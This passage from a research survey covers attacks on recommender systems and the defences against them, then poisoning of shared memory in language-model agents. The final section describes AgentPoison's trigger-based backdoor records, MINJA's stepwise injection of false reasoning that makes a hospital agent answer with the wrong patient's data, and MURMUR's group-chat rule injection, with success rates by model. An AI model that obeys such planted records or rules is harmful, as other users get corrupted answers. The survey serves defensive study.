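In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested how well RDMA and mean variance detect different attacks. They set both the attack size and the filler size at 5% and counted a fake account as detected if either measure differed significantly from the average for real users. One of their five attacks copies the profiles of real users and adds a top rating for the target. The table shows the percentage of fake accounts detected when the attacker knew all the ratings.

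| Attack | MovieLens | FilmTrust | BookCrossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Bandwagon, fillers near overall average | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Bandwagon, fillers near item averages | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Copies of real profiles | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The high recall figures in the first four rows cover only the fake accounts, and a detector can achieve 100% recall by flagging everyone. The result in the last row is worse for operators. A copied profile has the length, variety and inconsistencies of a real person's because a real person produced it, and only one of its ratings is false.

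Small attacks are also harder to detect. *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) reviewed about a dozen detectors and repeatedly found that they did poorly when there were few fake accounts or when each fake account rated few items. UnRAP, for instance, detected average and random attacks well but did poorly on bandwagon attacks with few filler items.

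These studies used different data and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *RecAD*, built a common test bench and ran several detectors against five attacks, including three recent ones that use neural networks. The ranges below cover all five attacks.

| Detector | Needs labelled examples | Fake accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
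| BayesDetector | Yes | 90–91% | 5–6% |
| CoDetector | Yes | 84–86% | 12–14% |
| DegreeSAD | Yes | 63% | 16% |
| SemiSAD | A few | 0% | 0% |
| Principal components | No | 0–6% | 1–2% |

The principal-component detector caught none of the random or segment profiles, although earlier researchers had reported near-perfect results on random attacks. Blank entries and the need to choose how many accounts to flag may explain part of the gap. In some cases, the detector helped the attacker. After Wang and colleagues used it to filter the data, the targets of the average attack ranked higher than before.

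### Why most flagged accounts are genuine

Even a good detector is usually wrong when it flags someone, because fake accounts are rare. Suppose that a service has 10,000 accounts, of which 50 are fake, and that its detector has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. It catches 47.5 fake accounts on average. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 genuine ones, or 497.5. Its precision is therefore

$$\frac{0.95\times50}{0.95\times50+0.05\times9{,}950}=\frac{47.5}{545}\approx 0.087$$

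Only about 9% of the accounts the detector flags are fake. To raise that to half with the same recall, its false alarm rate would have to be below 0.5%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts were fake, 68% of the accounts flagged by the original detector would be fake. Experiments with large attacks therefore make detectors look more precise than they would be in ordinary use.

In the RecAD results, BayesDetector's precision was about 90%, but its recall and false alarm rate imply that nearly 40% of the accounts in that test were fake. If only 50 of 10,000 accounts were fake, the same detector's precision would be about 8%.

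The harm from wrongly flagging genuine profiles depends on what the operator does next. Deleting a few hundred of them may hardly affect the recommendations, as the classifier experiments suggested. The neighbour-clustering scheme had a larger effect, increasing the average error by around 10% even when there was no attack. Banning people is more serious, and the mistakes would fall more heavily on people like Dan, whose honest ratings differ from everyone else's, because measures of deviation single them out. An operator can reduce the harm by giving suspicious accounts less weight or asking for more evidence instead of removing them.

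### Disguised profiles

Attackers could respond to each detector by removing the pattern it looked for. The simplest disguise is to give the target a 4 instead of a 5. Yang calls this a grey attack and notes that this small change makes a profile much less suspicious. It also defeats detectors that count only the most extreme ratings, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues.

Filler items can also give fake profiles away, because the classic average attack chooses them at random from the whole catalogue, while real people mostly rate popular items. The average-over-popular attack chooses fillers only from the most popular items. Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley recount that Hurley's group devised this attack after working out why detection with principal components worked, and then detected it with a statistical model of how people choose and rate items. Other researchers made the fake profiles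 diverse so that they would not cluster. Against a recommender that groups similar users together, a 5% attack with diverse profiles increased the number of predicted ratings of 4 or more by 40%, compared with about 10% for an ordinary average attack.

An attacker who knows the detector's exact rule can write profiles that just pass it. In one experiment, such profiles escaped detection but were somewhat less effective than the standard ones. A detector can therefore make an attack harder even if it catches no fake profiles.

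### Profiles from optimisation and imitation

All of the attacks so far follow recipes that a person wrote. In 2016, Li, Wang, Singh and Vorobeychik instead let an algorithm choose the fake ratings, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*. The attacker's problem has two levels:

$$\max_{F}\;A\big(\theta^{*}(F)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}(F)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;L(\theta;\,D\cup F)$$

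$D$ is the genuine data and $F$ the fake profiles. On the inner level, the recommender is trained by finding the internal numbers $\theta^{*}$ that minimise its prediction error $L$ on both. On the outer level, the attacker looks for the $F$ that makes the trained recommender best serve the attacker's purpose, $A$, for instance by giving the target high predicted ratings. The attacker starts with some fake ratings, calculates how a small change in each would affect $A$ after training, adjusts them in the direction that helps most, and repeats. Real ratings are whole numbers, so the attacker has to round the result at the end, which makes the attack somewhat less effective.

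In *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), Cheng, Huang and colleagues classify this as a white-box attack because the attacker needs to know the recommender's design and internal numbers. Later attacks need less of this knowledge. TrialAttack (2021) trains a local imitation of the recommender on data gathered from the web and optimises the profiles against it. PoisonRec (2020) uses reinforcement learning, trying out profiles and learning from how the real system responds.

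Other research aims to make fake profiles realistic. In a generative adversarial network, one model learns to produce fake profiles while another learns to tell them from real ones, until the fakes are hard to distinguish. AUSH (2020) starts from the profiles of real users and generates ratings to suit the attack. CopyAttack (2021) copies whole profiles from users of another service.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods with the older ones. The table gives the percentage of users whose top 50 recommendations included the target. The average and segment attackers knew all the data, while the others saw only 20% of it. AIA optimises its profiles against a stand-in for the recommender, and Leg-UP is a later method of generating profiles.

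| Attack | MovieLens | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Segment | 2.9 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| AIA | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42.8 |
| AUSH | 4.3 | 3.9 | 43.9 |
| Leg-UP | 2.8 | 1.6 | 22.9 |

AIA and AUSH were the most consistent attacks. On the Amazon dataset, which had only 3,179 users, they got an item in front of more than 40% of users when almost nobody would otherwise have seen it. On the Yelp dataset, which had 54,632 users, they had little effect, and the older attacks made the target item less visible.

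The more sophisticated profiles were not clearly harder to catch, since BayesDetector found about 90% of them, the same share as for the crude random attack. But it learned from labelled examples, which an operator facing a new attack would not have. The 2023 work on item vector shift likewise notes that detectors which examine user profiles recognise the signatures of known attacks and may miss new or mixed ones.

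### What an outsider can learn by crawling

Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker already has a lot of rating data. Aiolli and colleagues tested whether an outsider could collect enough of it by crawling, which means using a program to copy ratings from a site's public pages. Their simulated attacker began with no knowledge, visited 0.5% of the user and item pages, and used what it found to write fake profiles meant to promote one fairly popular item. The recommender was a standard nearest-neighbour system. They ran the test on seven datasets, from FilmTrust, with 1,507 users, to Netflix, with 480,188.

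Every attack based on crawled data failed on the four datasets without plotted results, which include Netflix. On the others, the attacks raised the target's predicted rating by about one point, but this was usually not enough to put the target in anyone's top ten. The exception was FilmTrust, where the attacks worked with every crawling strategy except random browsing, probably because the site was small and its users had rated many of the same films. BookCrossing was nearly as small, but its ratings were much sparser, and no attack worked on it. Crawling still identified up to 65% of a user's or item's nearest neighbours on a mid-sized dataset and up to 90% on a small one, information a competitor might find valuable.

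The fake accounts were also often easy to detect. On MovieLens, the two detection measures caught at least 84% of the profiles the attacker built from crawled data, excluding copies of real users. On BookCrossing, they caught at most 32%, but those profiles had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that the classic attacks are harder to carry out than laboratory studies with full data suggest. The evidence is weaker for optimised attacks, because Aiolli and colleagues did not test them. In the RecAD experiments, 20% of the Amazon data was enough for AIA and AUSH to succeed. The two studies suggest that large services have some protection from their size, which small services cannot count on.

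### Language models on both sides

Attackers can now promote an item without fake accounts if the recommender uses a language model to read item descriptions. In 2024, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* that a seller could make an item much more visible in such a system just by rewording its description. The change takes effect without retraining the model. A detector that examines accounts would miss this attack because only the item's text changes.

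Defenders have used language models to deal with unfamiliar attacks. LoRec, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues also introduced in 2024, uses a language model's general knowledge to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraudster, and gives suspicious users less weight in training. The hope is that broad knowledge of how people behave can be used to detect an implausible history even if it matches no known attack.

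The same knowledge could help an attacker. A language model could give each fake account coherent tastes and its own writing style, and an agent could run the accounts for months at an ordinary pace. This would remove the shared template and the sudden burst of activity. The accounts would still need to favour the same item eventually, so a common target may be the most durable clue.

It is still uncertain how well any of this works outside the laboratory. Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley wrote in 2015 that nobody knew how closely real attacks resembled the researchers' models, because e-commerce companies were reluctant to reveal their weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that data on fake users from working systems was still not readily available. Researchers therefore still train and test detectors largely on attacks that other researchers have designed.

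### What every detector assumed

All of these detectors need many profiles that they can compare number by number. RDMA requires an average for each item, and correlation requires two people to have rated the same things. Entries in a shared agent memory can seldom be compared this way. Software can turn text into numbers that reflect its topic, but two notes on the same topic may give opposite instructions. A recommender with thousands of users can also establish what normal behaviour looks like, while a team of ten people who share an agent may all have different jobs and no typical behaviour in common.

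The detectors also depend on attackers having to act in bulk, because they detect the correlations, common targets and bursts of activity that result. If a single bad entry is enough to mislead an agent, the attacker needs only one account, which may belong to a real colleague with a long, honest history.

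## Limiting the influence of any one contributor, 2007 to 2023

Robust aggregation combines many contributions so that a bounded number of dishonest ones cannot change the result much. An operator using it can assume that some fake accounts will get through instead of trying to identify them.

### Means, medians and capped errors

Suppose ten honest customers each give a book a 2, and a seller then adds four fake ratings of 5. The mean rises from 2 to 2.86, but the median, the middle rating when all are put in order, stays at 2. With eleven fake ratings, the fakes are in the majority and the median jumps to 5, while the mean rises only to 3.57. The fake ratings here have no effect on the median until they make up half of all the ratings.

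The median does so well partly because the honest customers agree. If their ratings were instead spread evenly, with two each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median would start at 3. Four fake 5s would raise the median to 4 but the mean only to 3.57. The median also needs many honest ratings for each item, so it can't protect a new book with two honest ratings from three fake ones.

Mehta and Nejdl carried the idea into matrix factorisation. Ordinary factorisation minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so a rating that is 3 points away from its prediction pulls on the model six times as hard as one that is half a point away. A robust version uses a penalty that grows more slowly for large errors. The Huber function is a common choice. For an error $x$ and a threshold $k$, the penalty is

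$$\rho(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12x^2 & \text{if } |x|\le k\\ k|x|-\tfrac12k^2 & \text{if } |x|>k\end{cases}$$

Beyond the threshold, a more extreme rating pulls no harder. With a single book and a threshold of 1, the estimate that minimises the total penalty lies between the mean and the median:

| Fake ratings of 5, added to ten honest 2s | Mean | Huber estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
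| 4 | 2.86 | 2.40 | 2 |
| 11 | 3.57 | 4.09 | 5 |

In a full factorisation, the cap protects less than the table suggests, because the model also learns a list of numbers for each fake account. If those numbers fit the account's ratings closely, the errors stay small and the cap does not take effect. In 2008, Mehta and Nejdl called the results of robust factorisation unsatisfactory and instead combined factorisation with their principal-component detector.

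### The influence limiter

A median gives a stranger's rating the same weight as a rating from someone who has given good advice for years. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an algorithm, first published in 2007, that weights them differently. The algorithm caps how far each account can change the output and raises that cap, called an influence limit, as the account proves accurate. Resnick and Sami had in mind sites such as Digg, where users voted on news articles and people could buy votes in a side market.

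The algorithm keeps a separate set of reputations for each person who receives recommendations. Suppose it is predicting the probability that Maya will like a book, and that other customers rate the book one after another before she does. For each of them, it works as follows:

1. **Starting reputation.** A new account starts with a reputation $R=c/n$. Here $n$ is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and $c$ is the total damage the operator will tolerate.
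2. **Capped influence.** Let $p$ be the prediction before the account's rating and $q$ the prediction if the rating counted in full. The system moves only part of the way, to $p'=p+\beta(q-p)$, where $\beta$ is the smaller of $R$ and 1.
3. **Scoring.** Maya eventually reads the book and reports $y$, which is 1 if she liked it and 0 if not. The system compares the squared errors of the two predictions and updates the reputation:

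$$R_{\text{new}}=R+\beta\left[(p-y)^2-(q-y)^2\right]$$

Suppose $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 100, so everyone starts with a reputation of 0.01. An honest newcomer's rating would move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 if it counted in full, but the system moves it only to 0.504. Maya likes the book, so the newcomer's reputation rises by 24%, to 0.0124. After 22 equally good ratings, the newcomer's reputation exceeds 1 and further ratings count in full. A fake account that tries to move the prediction from 0.5 to 1 for a book Maya dislikes moves it only to 0.505 and loses three quarters of its reputation.

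The bound on damage follows from the update rule. Squared errors here are never larger than 1, so an account can lose at most the reputation it has, and $R$ never falls below zero. The harm to the prediction is never larger than the reputation lost, because moving part of the way towards a bad prediction adds at most that fraction of the squared error that moving all the way would add. One account can therefore do no more net damage than its starting reputation, $c/n$, and $n$ accounts together can do no more than $c$. The bound holds whatever share of the raters is honest. With $c=1$, the most damage they can do in total is equivalent to turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one.

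An account that only repeats what the system already predicts gains nothing, since $p$ and $q$ are then the same. A dishonest account can still build a reputation with honest ratings and later use it to mislead people about one important book. Resnick and Sami accept this and limit net damage over all items instead of damage to any single item, because a permanent cap would waste what good raters know. The accounting is fair when measured by prediction error, but not necessarily by what matters to the people involved. Twenty slightly better predictions about books Maya would have bought anyway may not make up for one bad purchase.

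When limiting an account's influence, the algorithm counts only the immediate change each rating causes. But a rating can also alter how the system interprets later ratings, and an attacker who knows the recommender's formula can work out that effect in advance. Resnick and Sami left this problem open.

### Why resisting more fake accounts costs honest users more

A low starting reputation limits the influence of fake accounts, but it also wastes the first ratings of honest ones. In the example above, an honest newcomer needed 22 good ratings to gain full influence when the operator planned for 100 fake accounts. Planning for 10,000 lowers the starting reputation to 0.0001 and raises the requirement to 43 good ratings. The wait only roughly doubles because it grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts planned for. In general, the information lost from each honest rater is at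 most proportional to $\log(n/c)$.

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that a better algorithm could not avoid this loss of information. In the worst case, any recommender with the same protection has to discard an amount of information proportional to $\log(n/c)$ from every genuine rater, or about $\log n$ for a fixed level of tolerable damage.

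An account that guesses at random can look knowledgeable for a while. If 1,024 fake accounts guess at random whether Maya will like each book, on average one of them will be right ten times in a row. With about a million accounts, one will be right twenty times in a row. An operator who gives accounts full influence after ten correct ratings will therefore sometimes give it to a random guesser. The only remedy is to wait until a record is too long for luck to explain, and knowledgeable newcomers have to wait just as long because at first they look the same as lucky guessers.

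If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, no account's record is long enough to justify trusting it, and a safe system has to ignore everybody. The influence limiter therefore works only if identities are scarce enough for the operator to choose a realistic $n$. It also needs Maya to keep reporting what she thought of the books. The system would discard only a modest share of the information on a site where people rate hundreds of items, but where most people rate five, it would discard nearly everything they contribute.

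### Learning from a user's own history

Yan and Van Roy found that some recommenders limit manipulation without keeping reputations. Their result applies to what they call linear algorithms, which predict ratings from a probability model of customers' tastes. When a linear algorithm learns from a mix of honest and fake data, the resulting model is an average of the models it would learn from each part alone, weighted by each part's share of the data.

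As Maya rates more books, the algorithm gives more weight to the part that has predicted her ratings better. Suppose 10% of the profiles are fake, so the odds against the fake part start at 9 to 1. If each of her ratings is twice as likely under the honest part as under the fake part, the odds after five ratings are 288 to 1. Fake profiles can keep their weight only by predicting her ratings well, and then they do little harm.

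Yan and Van Roy turned this argument into a bound. For a user who has rated $m$ items, when a share $r$ of the profiles are fake,

$$\text{distortion}\le\frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion here is the average difference between the predicted probabilities with and without the fake profiles, on a scale used in information theory. It also implies a limit on the typical change in a predicted rating, measured as a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 1:

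$$\text{change in prediction}\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

Suppose a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time, and 10% of its data becomes fake. It can keep its accuracy at 75% or better by asking each new user for 21 ratings before recommending anything. By the same formula, if half the data were fake, it would need 139 ratings. The bound holds even if the attackers cooperate and know all the honest ratings.

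Nearest-neighbour algorithms have no such guarantee. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which all honest users have the same tastes but each leaves some products unrated. For every honest profile, the attacker adds a fake one that copies its ratings and fills the blanks with wrong ones. However many products a new user rates, some fake profiles match those ratings perfectly. The prediction for the next product excludes honest users who left it blank but includes their fake copies, which make up a third of the neighbours for half of the products. The typical change in the predictions stays at about 0.24, however long the user's history is.

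Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix data, using 4,000 people's ratings of 500 films as the honest data and another 1,000 people as test users. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles that promoted half of the films, making up 10%, 30% or 50% of all profiles. The fake profiles distorted the nearest-neighbour algorithm far more than the bound for linear algorithms would allow. A linear algorithm and a naive Bayes algorithm, which behaves like a linear one when there is enough data, both stayed within the bound. All three made reasonable predictions, though worse than Netflix's own, and Yan and Van Roy had not tried to maximise their accuracy. They add that the methods based on principal components in Mehta and Nejdl's 2008 tests are also approximately linear under certain assumptions, which may explain why those methods held up fairly well.

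The bound is an average over products, but a seller usually cares about only one. With 10% fake profiles, the bound would allow all of the distortion to fall on a single book, shifting its predicted rating by 0.23, or nearly one star on a five-star scale. It also gives new users little protection, because it relies on each user's own past ratings. Unlike the influence limiter, however, the bound depends on the share of fake profiles rather than their number, so the operator of a large service can tolerate more of them as long as honest profiles grow in proportion.

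### DSybil and the search for reliable guides

On many sites, fake voters can easily outnumber honest ones. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) note in *DSybil* that perhaps 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any given item. If an attacker gets one account from each of 100,000 hijacked computers, a site that simply counts votes would need 10 to 100 million honest users to outvote those accounts.

DSybil is meant for services such as Digg, where each item is either good or bad for a given user and the user wants some good items, not all of them. It assumes that some honest voters, called guides, share the user's taste and seldom vote for anything the user would dislike. The guides are not known in advance, so DSybil identifies them by keeping a trust score for every voter, separately for each user, starting at zero. It uses only votes in favour of an item, because Yu and colleagues proved that votes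 against would not improve the result.

Suppose Alice wants a news story to read. If the combined trust of a story's voters reaches a fixed threshold, DSybil recommends it. If no story qualifies, it picks one at random. What happens next depends on Alice's verdict:

- If the story was bad, every voter for it loses half of their trust.
- If the story was good and had been picked at random, the voters with no trust share a small fixed amount between them. Then the trust of everyone who voted for it doubles.
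- If the story was good and its voters had already reached the threshold, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule keeps fake accounts from earning trust by voting for stories that trusted voters already support. Yu and colleagues point out that rewarding the earliest voters instead would not solve this, since an attacker who can guess which stories will be popular could rush to vote for them first. The rule's drawback is that real guides also earn nothing in those rounds. Sharing out a fixed amount of starting trust is equally important, because if every new account received its own allowance, an attacker could collect unlimited trust by opening more accounts.

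The expected number of bad recommendations is at most proportional to $D\log M$, where $M$ is the largest number of fake voters on any one item and $D$ is the smallest number of guides who together voted for a large share of the good items, such as 60%. $D$ tends to be small because a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes. The bound grows with the logarithm of $M$ because a guide may start with as little as about one part in $M$ of the trust, but that share doubles with each success. Going from a billion fake voters to ten billion adds only three or four doublings.

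Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg. With ten billion fake voters on every story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of its recommendations were bad. The figure was 6% if the user had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and 4% if they had used it for a month, because real guides had already gained trust.

This is consistent with the result about unlimited fake accounts, because DSybil allows any number of them over time but assumes a limit on how many can vote for one item. To enforce a limit, Yu and colleagues suggest requiring every voter to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once an item has, say, a billion votes. An attacker with a million computers could then maintain about ten billion voting accounts. Identities can therefore be easy to create, as long as each vote takes some effort. The method also needs guides who vote often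 and steady feedback from each user. Yu and colleagues say that it does not yet suit Netflix or Amazon, where people expect finer distinctions than good and bad.

### Christiano's protocol for people who rarely meet

DSybil and the influence limiter both learn whom Alice can trust by repeatedly comparing each voter's advice with her own verdicts. But on a large marketplace, she may never encounter the same reviewer twice. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses this case by combining everyone's experience.

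In each round, a user accepts or declines a chance to interact with another user or with a resource, such as a restaurant. If they accept, they receive a payoff, which may be negative, and report it. The protocol keeps a table of the probability that it will let each pair of participants interact. Every probability starts at 1. After each report, a learning algorithm proposes small changes that raise some probabilities and lower others.

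The aim is for any group of honest users to do nearly as well as if they had known one another from the start and dealt only with members of the group. When the protocol recommends resources, the group also includes the resources worth using. If a group were doing much worse, it would help to raise the numbers within the group and lower those between members and outsiders. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed change of this kind, so large improvements cannot remain available for long. The algorithm doesn't need a list of the group's members, and the guarantee covers every possible group at once, including groups with incompatible tastes.

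With $N$ participants, $T$ interactions in total and payoffs between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, the group's total payoff falls short of this ideal by at most an amount proportional to

$$\rho\sqrt[3]{NT^2}$$

If the average number of interactions per participant grows eightfold, the shortfall per interaction halves. For a given share of honest users, the shortfall per honest user does not depend on the community's size. Christiano also proved that no protocol can avoid a loss proportional to $\rho\sqrt{NT}$, because honest users must go through some bad interactions before they can tell who is dishonest.

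Christiano (2016) presented a later version under the same title at the Conference on Learning Theory. Its method works even if most users are malicious, and the number of interactions each user needs before behaviour becomes nearly optimal does not grow with the size of the community.

The 2014 paper describes several practical problems with its protocol. Participants need verifiable identities, and honest ones have to report their payoffs truthfully, although they could sometimes gain by understating them. Each additional dishonest participant can cause some additional loss, and Christiano concedes that the bounds are not tight enough to discourage someone from creating many of them. One possible remedy is a deposit that covers any damage a newcomer might do. The protocol only screens opportunities that someone else proposes, so it can help a user decide whether a restaurant is worth trying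 but not which of a hundred is best. In one plausible setting, each user would need tens of thousands of interactions before the guarantee became useful, though Christiano thought better analysis might reduce this to hundreds.

### Voting among models trained on different users

All of the reputation methods need users to report later how good the advice was. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that does not depend on such reports. If there are only a few fake accounts, a small random sample of users will probably contain none of them. The system therefore trains many recommenders, each on a different random sample, and gives each user the $N$ items that the most models recommended.

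A recommender is $(e,r)$-provably robust for a user if at least $r$ of the $N$ items it would recommend without an attack stay on the list when an attacker adds up to $e$ fake accounts. The attacker may know the algorithm and all the genuine ratings, and may choose any ratings for the fake accounts. The operator chooses $e$ and calculates $r$ for each user. $r$ shrinks as $e$ grows and can reach zero.

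A simplified case shows how many fake accounts such a vote can withstand. Take a service with 943 genuine users, the number in the smaller MovieLens dataset, which trains each model on 50 accounts and recommends one film to Maya. Only the models whose samples include Maya can vote on her recommendation. Let $g$ be the share of those models whose samples contain no fake accounts. In the worst case, all the other models vote for the runner-up, so the leading film is certain to win only if its original lead, as a share of the votes, is more than

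$$\frac{1-g}{g}$$

With five fake accounts, $g$ is about 77%, and the top film needs a lead of just over 30 percentage points. With 20 fake accounts, $g$ is about 35% and the required lead is more than 100 points, so there is no guarantee. If each model used only 20 accounts, a lead of about 50 points would withstand 20 fakes. But each model would then reflect the tastes of only 20 people, so its recommendations would probably be worse and large leads less common.

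There are far too many possible samples to train a model on each, so Jia and colleagues train a manageable number and use statistical confidence limits to estimate how models trained on the rest would vote. The resulting guarantee holds for every user at once, with a probability that the operator chooses. They tested PORE on three MovieLens datasets with two kinds of recommender. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as a single recommender trained on all the data. Its guarantees were much stronger than those of an earlier voting defence for classifiers, which they had adapted to recommenders.

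PORE is better at protecting the quality of a list than at keeping a particular product off it. If the guarantee covers eight of Maya's ten recommendations, a seller's book may still take one of the other two places, which may be all the seller wants. The calculation also starts from clean data, so an operator can use it to estimate how much a future attack could change, but not to find out whether somebody has already tampered with the ratings.

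Above all, the vote depends on many people knowing roughly the same things. Thousands of users may have rated a popular film, so a small sample of them can still show that the film is good. In a team of ten people who share an agent, perhaps only one has recorded how to restart a certain server. If each model were given the notes of three randomly chosen members, about 70% of the models would not receive that record, and a majority vote would discard it even though it was correct.

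## Poisoning memory that agents share between users, 2024 to 2026

Early research on poisoning agent memory assumed that the attacker could write to the store directly. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a few records, each pairing a request that contained an unusual trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. Agents usually find relevant records by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. The researchers searched for a trigger that would give any request containing it an embedding unlike those of normal requests. Agents then retrieved the planted records when the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved almost normally.

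They tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, the clinical database agent described earlier. When a request contained the trigger, the agents retrieved planted records 82% of the time and carried out the harmful action 63% of the time. Fewer than one record in 1,000 was planted, and a single one could be enough. But the attacker needed access to the database and a way to get the trigger into somebody else's request, and ordinary users of a shared agent seldom have either.

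### Planting records through ordinary questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Anyone with an account can use their attack, MINJA, on an agent that keeps one memory bank for all its users. Suppose Mallory wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. Like EHRAgent, this agent reuses its old records, including its reasoning, as worked examples.

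1. Mallory asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent writes out reasoning that begins with this false link, answers from B's data and stores the whole exchange.
2. Mallory asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. Each time, the agent retrieves the earlier records and copies their reasoning, so it needs less prompting to make the switch.
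3. Eventually the store contains a normal-looking question about patient A next to reasoning that leads to patient B. When a doctor asks about patient A, the agent retrieves this record because the questions are alike, and makes the same switch.

By the last step, Mallory's question contains nothing suspicious. The false link is in the reasoning, which the agent wrote itself.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on EHRAgent, a web-shopping agent called RAP and a question-answering agent. For each of nine victim-target pairs, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless requests from other users. They repeated some tests with 25 to 100 harmless requests. The table shows how often the agent made the switch when a victim user later asked about the affected patient, drug, product or term.

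| Agent | What the attacker changes | Records retrieved | Main test | 25 harmless requests | 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III data | Patient | 4 | 57.0% | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| EHRAgent, eICU data | Medication | 4 | 90.0% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| RAP with GPT-4 | Product | 3 | 77.4% | – | – |
| RAP with GPT-4o | Product | 3 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Question answering | Answer | 5 | 68.9% | – | – |

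Across all the main tests, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the false reasoning, and the average attack success rate was 76.8%. On requests unrelated to the victim, the clinical and shopping agents' performance fell by less than two percentage points, so an operator monitoring overall performance would probably not notice the attack. Lam and Riedl's fake accounts similarly barely changed their recommender's average error.

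User feedback gave little protection. The shopping agent stored only purchases that satisfied the user, but the attacker was the user who judged the poisoned purchases. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter avoids this problem because it relies on the judgment of the person who receives the advice, not the person who contributed it.

### Competition from legitimate records

The fall from 68.9% to 31.1% in the first row suggests that legitimate records can crowd out planted ones. Dong and colleagues think this happened because questions in the MIMIC-III tests are short and similar from patient to patient. A planted record about patient A therefore has to compete with many similar records about other patients.

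Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this competition directly in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They tried 50 versions of the patient-switching attack, first on an empty store and then on one that held six legitimate records, four of them general clinical questions and two about the victim patient. The agent retrieved the records whose text needed the fewest single-character changes to match the new question.

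| Records already in the store | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

When the agent retrieved three records, six legitimate ones in memory were enough to stop nearly all the attacks. The legitimate records about the victim mentioned only that patient, so they matched the new question better than the planted records, which mentioned two. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference. Retrieving more records helped the attacker, because planted records that had ranked too low then reached the agent. In the last row, the GPT-4o-mini agent could retrieve all six legitimate records and all four planted ones.

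Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out in a real hospital, where the store may hold millions of records. Their evidence is thin because they tested only one pair of patients and one question, with at most four attack questions, compared with the 15 that Dong and colleagues used. A large store may not help much by itself, since the extra harmless requests in the MINJA tests did little to protect the medication and shopping agents. Those requests did not mention the victim's drug or product, whereas two of the six records in the later study were about the victim. If records about the victim provide most of the protection, a newly admitted patient with no records would lack it. Lam and Riedl found the same weakness in recommenders, where the films with the fewest ratings were the easiest to promote.

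### A rule from one member of a group chat

When users share a conversation, the attacker does not have to predict which records the agent will retrieve, because the agent sees the whole conversation. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. For example, a member of a group chat might tell the agent to include a certain link in every future reminder. The agent accepts this as a rule and later adds the link to a reminder for somebody else.

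In their threat model, some members of the group are attackers and the rest are honest. Attackers can send a limited number of messages through the normal interface, but they cannot see inside the agent or change the chat history. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions while serving an honest user.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent reads. Developers can partly protect agents by training the model to treat such material as information rather than instructions. That training does not help in a group chat, where the agent is supposed to follow instructions from several people. Language models also learn to distinguish the operator, the user and their own replies, but not one user from another.

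To measure the problem, Patlan and colleagues adapted tests written for single-user agents. They used 50 airline tasks with three attacks, 40 office tasks with six attacks and 21 Slack tasks with five attacks. Pairing each task with every attack for its setting gives 495 combinations. A language model played the users. In some airline tasks, one simulated traveller wanted to know the baggage allowance while a companion had the booking number. The agent saw every message, but each simulated user saw only those about their own task.

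The researchers first ran one attack and one honest task at a time, with and without a filter meant to catch prompt injections. They then ran one attack followed by five honest tasks in the same conversation, 103 times for each model.

| Model | Attack success | With filter | Runs with at least one of five tasks affected | Runs with at least four affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 103 | 87 |
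| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 69 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 35 | 8 |

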